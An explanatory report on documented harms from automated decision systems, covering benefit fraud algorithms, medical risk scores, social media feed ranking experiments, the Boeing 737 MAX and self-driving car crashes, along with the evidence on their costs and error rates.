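The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. All debts based on averaging alone were unlawful, even when the person had been overpaid. Nobody recalculated every case, so the share of people who owed nothing is unknown.

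Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the program began, that averaging did not fit the law. Ministers still insisted for years that the program was working as intended and that people could correct any mistake by sending in their records. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how members of an appeals tribunal rejected the method many times while it was in use. The department usually did not appeal these decisions, which kept them out of public view and let it keep using the method on everyone else. In November 2019 it conceded a case in the Federal Court and stopped using the method.

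A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Prime Minister's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* repeated those words. The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The government refunded about A$750 million. A class action settlement, which a court approved in 2021, added A$112 million, or less than A$300 a person on average. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after new evidence emerged about what officials had known.

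### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch case, officials and courts applied a harsh written rule, and officials used a learned model to help decide whom to examine. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit, according to the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

Under the written rule, a parent who could not prove every part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family received €12,000 towards costs of €13,000, but could prove only €900 of its €1,000 share. The tax office, which ran the benefit, would demand the full €12,000 back, not just €100. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

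The tax office introduced the model in 2013 to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. It learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applications with high scores went to an official for checking. The official did not know why a score was high, and so could not tell whether nationality had contributed to it.

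A model of this kind can reinforce its own bias. If officials check families with foreign backgrounds more closely, they find more missing receipts among them, and the model then learns to rate such families as risky. It is unclear how much this happened. Many parents came under suspicion through tips and investigations of whole childcare agencies, and they would have faced the same repayment demands without the model.

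When the regulator's investigation became public in May 2019, the tax office denied using nationality to choose people for checks, DutchNews.nl (2019) reported. In 2020 the regulator concluded that the tax office had done so unlawfully, and the regulator's chairman said "We were misled several times", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The tax office said it needed the data to fight organised fraud, but the regulator rejected this as unnecessary and prohibited, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In 2018 the tax office still held nationality data on 1.4 million people that it should have deleted in 2014.

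The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million, and later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Both fines only moved money within the state. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 found that the government had acted illegally and that members of parliament and the press had whipped up alarm about fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

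The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, though no inquiry has established an overall error rate for its decisions. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress by 2025, and the government had accepted a little over 40,000 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, for a total of more than €1.2 billion. Courts placed well over 1,000 children of affected parents in care, but the national statistics office compared these families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made such orders more likely.

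In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### A score that used spending to measure illness

Medical risk scores can also treat people unequally without using data on race or nationality. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a learned system that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The system predicted each patient's costs for the following year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of how ill the patient would be.

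The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. So the score made them look healthier than they were.

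The hospital automatically considered patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

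This is a clear case of a proxy objective. The developers built the model to predict costs, and it did, so a test of its accuracy on costs would not have revealed a problem. The study did not measure how many people became sicker or died because they didn't get the extra help, and selection for the program did not guarantee a place.

The system's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. When the researchers and the company tried a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%. Reporters identified the maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth, and New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth to demand changes. Optum replied that the cost prediction was only one of several pieces of information its product gave doctors. A 2024 federal rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination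 in such tools.

### The Epic sepsis model

Software from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic patient records, included a learned model that warned staff about patients likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, but few outsiders had tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays.

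The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. About seven of every eight alerts would have been false, and the model would have missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

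Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the alert level to their own patients. Doing so could reduce false alarms or missed cases, but generally by increasing the other, and it does not change the AUC. Outside tests of the first model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

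Timing probably explains some of this spread. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and antibiotics, those orders become strong clues in the patient's record. A prediction that uses them can be accurate but not useful, because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

Epic released a second version and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. A study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These are much better than the first version's results, but most alerts were still false and performance varied considerably between institutions. None of these tests measured how many patients the first model harmed. A case the model misses does no harm if a nurse notices the illness anyway, while frequent false alerts may lead staff to ignore a real one.

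### How the errors lasted so long

In all three benefit cases, the agency acted first and left the claimant to prove it wrong. This reduced the agency's work in checking its decisions. It also distorted the evidence about accuracy, because people who gave up or never received the letter looked the same in the records as people who were guilty. A low number of appeals could therefore look like evidence that the system worked.

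Contesting a decision took time, documents and often a lawyer, and the people affected had lost their jobs or depended on benefits. Brian Russell, a Michigan electrician, lost $11,000 of his tax refund before he knew he had been accused of anything. When he reached the agency by phone, he learned that he had missed the deadline to appeal. A law clinic eventually won his case, but by then he had declared bankruptcy and gone without some of his diabetes treatment. The hospital patients were in an even weaker position because they had no decision letter to dispute. Researchers found the bias in the spending-based score only because they had access to both the scores and the medical records.

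Forecast savings from Robodebt had reached about A$4.7 billion, but the forecasts left out most of these costs. The royal commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the cost of running and unwinding the program at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the 2025 settlement.

Even that figure covers only the government's own accounts. If 400,000 people each spent ten hours disputing a debt, and their time was worth A$25 an hour, they lost another A$100 million. The government's accounts also exclude distress and deaths. Economists disagree about how to value these, and the settlements do not measure them.

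## Recommendation systems and the experiments on their harm, 2016 to 2026

Social media feeds use clicks, replies and viewing time as stand-ins for what people want to see, much as the hospital risk score used spending as a stand-in for illness. Until 2016, Twitter (now X) and Instagram mostly showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Both then introduced ranked feeds, as Facebook had done years earlier, and later added more posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

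It is harder to show that a feed caused harm than that a fraud finding was false, because no single post is a wrong decision that a judge can reverse. Much of the evidence comes from experiments. Some compare using a platform with staying off it, and others compare different ways of ranking posts. The first kind doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because a platform could do a lot of harm that has little to do with how it ranks posts.

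### How a feed ranks posts

When a user opens the app, the system first collects candidate posts, about 1,500 of them in the version Twitter described in 2023. Learned models then predict what this user would do with each one. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company's staff have chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. With three predictions, the formula is:

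score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (viewing weight × expected minutes watched)

Suppose two videos compete for the top of a feed. One explains how to repair a bicycle, and in the other a man rants that cyclists are ruining the town.

| | Repair video | Rant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 12% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 6% |
| Expected minutes watched | 0.30 | 0.20 |
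| Score with every weight at 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Score with the reply weight at 10 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The predictions are the same in both rankings, but the rant moves to the top once the reply weight passes 3.6. The company may have raised that weight because it thought replies were a sign of friendly conversation, but the rant's replies come from people telling the man he is wrong.

Companies can also predict signs of displeasure and give them negative weights. If 0.1% of viewers would hide the repair video and 2% would hide the rant, a weight of −20 on hiding lowers the last two scores to 0.50 and 0.44, and the repair video ranks first again.

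Real weights can be very uneven. In the weights Twitter published with its code, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and a report to moderators counted against a post 738 times as much as a like counted for it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) points out that outsiders have been able to audit the code since March 2023. X has since changed the system.

In January 2018 Facebook changed the weights it used to rank posts, to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". It wanted more contact between friends and relatives, which it believed was good for them. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like was worth one point and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook's researchers later warned that the change rewarded outrage. Staff of a Polish political party told the company that they had responded to the change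 by increasing the share of their posts that were negative from half to 80%.

Feeds of this kind are mixed systems, in which models learn the predictions and people set the weights. Facebook's problems came from the weight it gave comments and from publishers changing what they posted to get more of them. Its models may still have predicted comments well.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Investigators for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and that most users in Myanmar treated it as the internet. They called the company's response slow and ineffective.

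The chair of the investigation had said that March that social media played a "determining role". The written report said, more cautiously, that someone independent still needed to examine how far posts and messages had led to violence.

Facebook commissioned its own review from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, and published it in November 2018. BSR agreed that people had used the platform to incite violence, and Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. BSR also wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood.

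Much of what went wrong in Myanmar could have happened on a platform with no ranking. Military officers used false identities to run pages, some of which posed as fan pages for pop stars. In September 2017 users themselves forwarded chain messages on Facebook Messenger, some warning Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack and others warning Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Facebook also had hardly any reviewers who could read the posts. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing reported content spoke Burmese.

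The best evidence about ranking is an internal Facebook document from 2020, which Amnesty International reported on in 2022. It concerned a video of Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches, whom Facebook had banned. Over 70% of the video's views came from people who were shown it as a suggestion after they played something else. Those viewers had not gone looking for Wirathu, so the recommendations clearly mattered. But nobody has published similar figures for 2017.

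There was also no comparison group, since nobody gave part of Myanmar a chronological feed. The army had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook arrived. It is reasonable to conclude that Facebook helped spread the hatred and that ranking probably made this worse, but there is no sound way to estimate what share of the deaths or displacement was due to either. The refugees suffered the harm, and when some of them asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project, it refused.

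### Life without Facebook

In 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and three co-authors published the first large randomized test of leaving a platform. Sunstein (2026) describes the experiment in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*. The researchers recruited 2,743 Facebook users through advertisements and asked how much each would need to be paid to stay off the site for four weeks. The median answer was $100. From the 61% who asked for less than $102, the researchers chose a group at random and paid them to deactivate their accounts shortly before the US elections of November 2018.

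Those who left were happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. The gain on a combined index was about 0.09 standard deviations (about two-thirds of people are usually within one standard deviation of the average). The researchers put this at 25% to 40% of the usual benefit of therapy. People who left also knew less about current politics, and their opinions on policy became less polarized.

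These people knew they had quit, which may have affected their answers, and the 39% who wanted more money were left out. A much larger trial of about 35,000 people before the 2020 election found smaller gains of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook and 0.04 from leaving Instagram.

Facebook opened to US colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. In a 2022 paper, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with about 430,000 responses to a long-running student health survey. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same months at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations more at the colleges with Facebook, a difference they put at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Students seemed to suffer from comparing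 themselves with others.

This comparison avoids a weakness of the paid trials, since whole campuses joined at once and no one had to be paid. But Facebook didn't launch its News Feed until September 2006, so most of these students had joined a site of profile pages with no ranked feed. The study is evidence that a social network can harm its users without any ranking, and it is a poor guide to an app that in 2026 shows mostly short videos from strangers.

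### Ranked and chronological feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched random groups of users to a chronological feed for three months. The trial covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The switched users spent much less time on the apps and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers found no detectable effect on political attitudes or on affective polarization, which is how much colder people feel towards the other party than towards their own.

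Related trials reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources and found no effect on polarization either. Meta did not control the conclusions, but other researchers later pointed out that it had temporary measures against misinformation in place for part of the trial. The ranked feed in the comparison was therefore not its usual one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation for the lack of effect in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid US users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

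| Change, in percentage points | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

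All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the right column are. On an index of all the questions about policy and news, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch affected well-being or affective polarization.

The ranked feed had somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% compared with 14.6%) and far fewer posts from news organizations (11.3% compared with 26.7%). People using the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those people switched back to the chronological feed. The Facebook users of 2020 may likewise have kept the habits and connections they had formed through years of ranked feeds.

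This explanation of the asymmetry is persuasive, but another possibility is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently to a ranked one. A move to the right is not a harm in itself, and many voters would welcome it. The finding matters because it shows that a company's ranking can shift its users' opinions even if nobody decided to persuade them.

Surveys of individuals can miss changes in the network around them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed consistently made online debate less segregated. This effect was visible only across the system as a whole.

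### Changing what the ranking rewards

Switching to a chronological feed removes the good effects of ranking along with the bad. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change. They wrote a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week during the 2024 US campaign, after three days with no changes. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. The extension moved posts containing at least four of these kinds down the feed for some users and added more such posts for others.

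People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the changes may be less lasting than this comparison suggests. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

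The study found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder political ones, although political posts got more than other posts. This counts against the common view that platforms must spread hostility to make money.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test so far, from September 2024 to February 2025. They gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate and reasoned posts, a second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from 95 reliable outlets.

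Taken together, the alternatives reduced the polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations and the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 points. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Well-being did not change, and users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes.

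The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on phones. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform made the change for everyone, because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post. The Polish party's reaction to Facebook's 2018 weights makes this plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

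Interventions in ranking can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a random group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest.

During the campaign week, these users' late-night viewing rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the platform ended the boost.

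Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed some users' interest in celebrity videos, which the system had missed. The system had shown these users few such videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them and continued to show few. When the users watched the campaign's reminders, the system, unlike the staff who designed the campaign, treated this as evidence of interest in celebrity videos and recommended more of them after the campaign ended.

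A reminder outside the feed would not have had this effect, at least not through the same mechanism. The result also suggests that short trials can mislead. If the platform had measured only how many people saw the reminders, it would have judged the campaign a success.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

Economists usually value a free product by asking how much money people would need to give it up. Because the price is zero, that sum is the consumer surplus. After a month away, the median participant in the 2018 Facebook trial still wanted about $86 to stay off for another month. Sunstein multiplies this by 250 million US users to estimate a surplus of $21.5 billion a month. But such estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a separate survey, Sunstein found that the median Facebook user would pay only $5 a month for access but would want $99 to stop using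 it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about a case that the usual measure leaves out, in which all participating students at their university, including themselves, would leave together. Students could demand payment for this or offer to pay for it.

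| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment offered for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Implied loss from being the only one to leave | $79 | $53 |

If a world without TikTok is valued at zero, the average user is at −$24, because she would pay $24 to live in that world. She would need to be paid $55 to quit by herself, so quitting by herself would put her at −$79. The usual measure counts the $55 difference as a benefit of TikTok. It treats being off TikTok while others use it as the neutral starting point, even though TikTok's popularity has made that position worse.

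It therefore makes sense for each student to stay, although many would be better off if nobody used the app. About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave together. When asked why they used a platform they wished did not exist, students most often mentioned fear of missing out.

To make the answers count, the researchers told students that a computer would draw a price and that their choices could determine whether they took part and what they were paid. They also ran the experiment with map apps, which people can go without and lose little when others use them. Students wanted a large payment for everyone to give up map apps, so the wording alone does not produce a negative value.

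The results come from a narrow group of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, all students and mostly women. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The joint exit also depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study estimated the chance of this at about 45%.

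Somewhat oddly, students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when they knew the researchers had asked the other participants to leave too. Some may have wanted to be among the few who remained.

The trap comes from the platform as a whole and would exist even with a chronological feed. Ranking could make it worse, since a company whose ranking rewards use has no reason to care whether people come for enjoyment or for fear of being left out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) recommends regulating features that make life worse for people without an account.

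### The dispute over small averages

Most of the effects in these experiments are smaller than 0.15 standard deviations. Researchers disagree about whether that is reassuring, and they disagree most strongly about teenagers, whom most of the trials did not include.

The figure that sceptics quote most comes from a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents, in which use of digital technology explained 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) recounts that eating potatoes explained about as much. The comparison makes the association sound smaller than it is. If half of a population used a technology and the other half did not, 0.4% of the variation would correspond to a gap in well-being of about 0.13 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of leaving Facebook. The study was correlational, so it can't show that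 technology caused the differences in well-being.

The same average harm can also be spread in different ways. A mean loss of 0.09 standard deviations could come from everyone losing 0.09, or from nine people in a hundred losing a full standard deviation while the rest lose nothing. Trials with a few thousand people often cannot distinguish these cases, and a trial that recruits healthy adults may miss the people who are harmed most.

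In *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, and Zachary Rausch argue that social media should be judged as a toy would be, by whether it is reasonably safe for children, rather than by averages. They conclude that it is not safe, citing surveys of teenagers, parents and teachers, company documents and experiments. In 2026, a US jury faced a similar question and held Meta and Google liable for harm to a young user.

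Exposure figures are sometimes used to support the same case. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 151 audits in which 8% to 10% of recommendations were potentially harmful, and compares this with defect rates in food and drugs. The comparison is loose because a contaminated meal makes many of the people who eat it ill, while most people who scroll past a harmful video probably come to no harm.

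Critics accept that some teenagers suffer but doubt that social media explains the general decline in teenagers' mental health. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* reports that the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers has challenged Haidt on this point. Unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more, which would also produce a correlation between social media use and poor mental health. Mansfield (2025) argues that persistent weaknesses in the research have distorted the understanding of social media's harms. The sceptics' work also has limits. A psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* said that one recent article by Odgers's team was neither a systematic review nor a meta-analysis.

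Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) observe in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* that expert bodies examined similar evidence and reached different conclusions.

Some of the disagreement is about how much harm a small average effect adds up to. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, argues that even an effect of 0.09 standard deviations could mean substantial harm across millions of young people, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026). In a US government survey, the share of people aged 12 to 17 who had had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8.2% in 2011 to 20.1% in 2021. If depressive symptoms follow a bell curve and everyone's symptoms worsened by 0.09 standard deviations, the 8.2% would become about 9.6%. Among 25 million teenagers, that would be roughly 350,000 more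 with depression.

It is also only about an eighth of the increase that took place. To account for the rest, social media would have to affect teenagers much more than it affected the adults in the Facebook trial, or do most of its damage by changing how groups behave, for example by replacing time that friends used to spend together. One person leaving for a month would not bring that time back, so the trials cannot rule out a group effect, though they do not support one either.

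## Aircraft and cars under automated control, 2018 to 2026

After an aircraft or car crash, investigators can often use recorded data to reconstruct what the software did from second to second, which nobody can do for the effects of a social media feed. They can then distinguish perception errors from bad design, poor human supervision and failures to tell regulators what went wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

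Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward on the wing. At steep angles the engines tended to lift the nose, so Boeing added a rule-based program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push it down. MCAS relied on a small vane on the side of the plane to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

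In simplified form, the program worked like this:

1. If the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up and the vane shows too steep an angle, tilt the horizontal tail to lower the nose, by up to 2.5 degrees over about 10 seconds.
2. If a pilot uses the electric switch to tilt the tail back, stop.
3. Wait five seconds. If the vane still shows too steep an angle, start again.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air plane in Indonesia read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. In response, the plane's automated flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous evening, another crew had faced the same fault in the same plane and survived by switching off the motor that moved the tail.

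The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then calculated that without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a vane failed, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

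A bad sensor reading started both accidents, but the main failure was in design. Sensors break, and Boeing had let readings from a single sensor trigger repeated movements of the tail. During testing, it had also raised the movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, while still assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and later admitted that two employees had deceived the FAA about the system. It had a commercial reason to play down the change, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training for the MAX.

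Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. The revised MCAS compares readings from both vanes and activates only once for each steep climb. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, of which $8.3 billion was compensation for customers and the rest was extra production cost. Southwest said the grounding reduced its operating income by $828 million in 2019. The compensation moved part of the airlines' losses to Boeing's shareholders, so adding the two companies' figures would count some of the cost twice.

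The families of the dead received much less in total. A 2021 settlement with US prosecutors included $500 million for them, about $1.4 million for each of the 346 victims. A 2025 agreement added $444.5 million. Most families also settled privately with Boeing. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of one passenger, Shikha Garg. For comparison, US transport officials value a life saved at over $13 million when they assess safety rules.

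### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road. The car's software was a mixed system. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

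At 43 miles per hour, a car covers about 350 feet in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road stops it in less than 100 feet. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. To reduce false alarms, it had also programmed that software to wait a second before reacting to an emergency. The remaining safeguard was a human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. Investigators named the operator's inattention as the main cause, but they also criticized Uber for failing to monitor its operators. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one some months earlier. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

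Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software, also a mixed system, then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Losing track of the woman was a failure of perception, and moving the car after a collision without knowing where she was also reflected poor design.

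Incomplete disclosure did the most damage to Cruise. The company told regulators about the collision but left the dragging out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff. Its federal and state penalties came to about $2.1 million, and it reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the whole loss can't be attributed to the collision.

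Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must keep watching the road while it is on. In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone while using Autopilot and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran off the end of a road at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend.

In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The plaintiffs argued mainly that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't built for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also accused Tesla of withholding crash data that an expert later recovered from the car. Tesla blamed the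 driver and said it would appeal.

### Counting crashes by the mile

These cases do not show how often such systems fail, but the evidence on that is better for driving than for trading, benefits or social media. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says the rule covers every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag inflates, as well as many minor bumps.

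The federal reports give the number of crashes but not the miles driven. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage by city, along with the official report numbers, so outsiders can check its calculations. For human drivers, states publish police-reported crashes and estimated mileage.

Comparisons can still go wrong if the two sides count different things. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi firm's figures cover every crash involving one of its vehicles, so the fair comparison is with the crashed-vehicle rate of 3.3.

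Insurance claims provide a separate check, because a person whose car is damaged has a reason to claim even if the police did not attend. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

There is no equally good crash rate for Autopilot. Tesla publishes figures for miles between crashes, but people use driver assistance mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent than on city streets.

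### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had seven crashes with pedestrians that caused an injury, or 0.026 per million miles (one every 39 million miles). Human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance, or 0.343 per million miles. Waymo's rate is therefore about 92% lower (it reports 93%, working from unrounded figures).

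Seven crashes is a small enough count that chance could have changed it substantially. If chance alone explains the variation, a fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from about 3 to 14 such crashes could plausibly have had seven. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is therefore 84% to 97%.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
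|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

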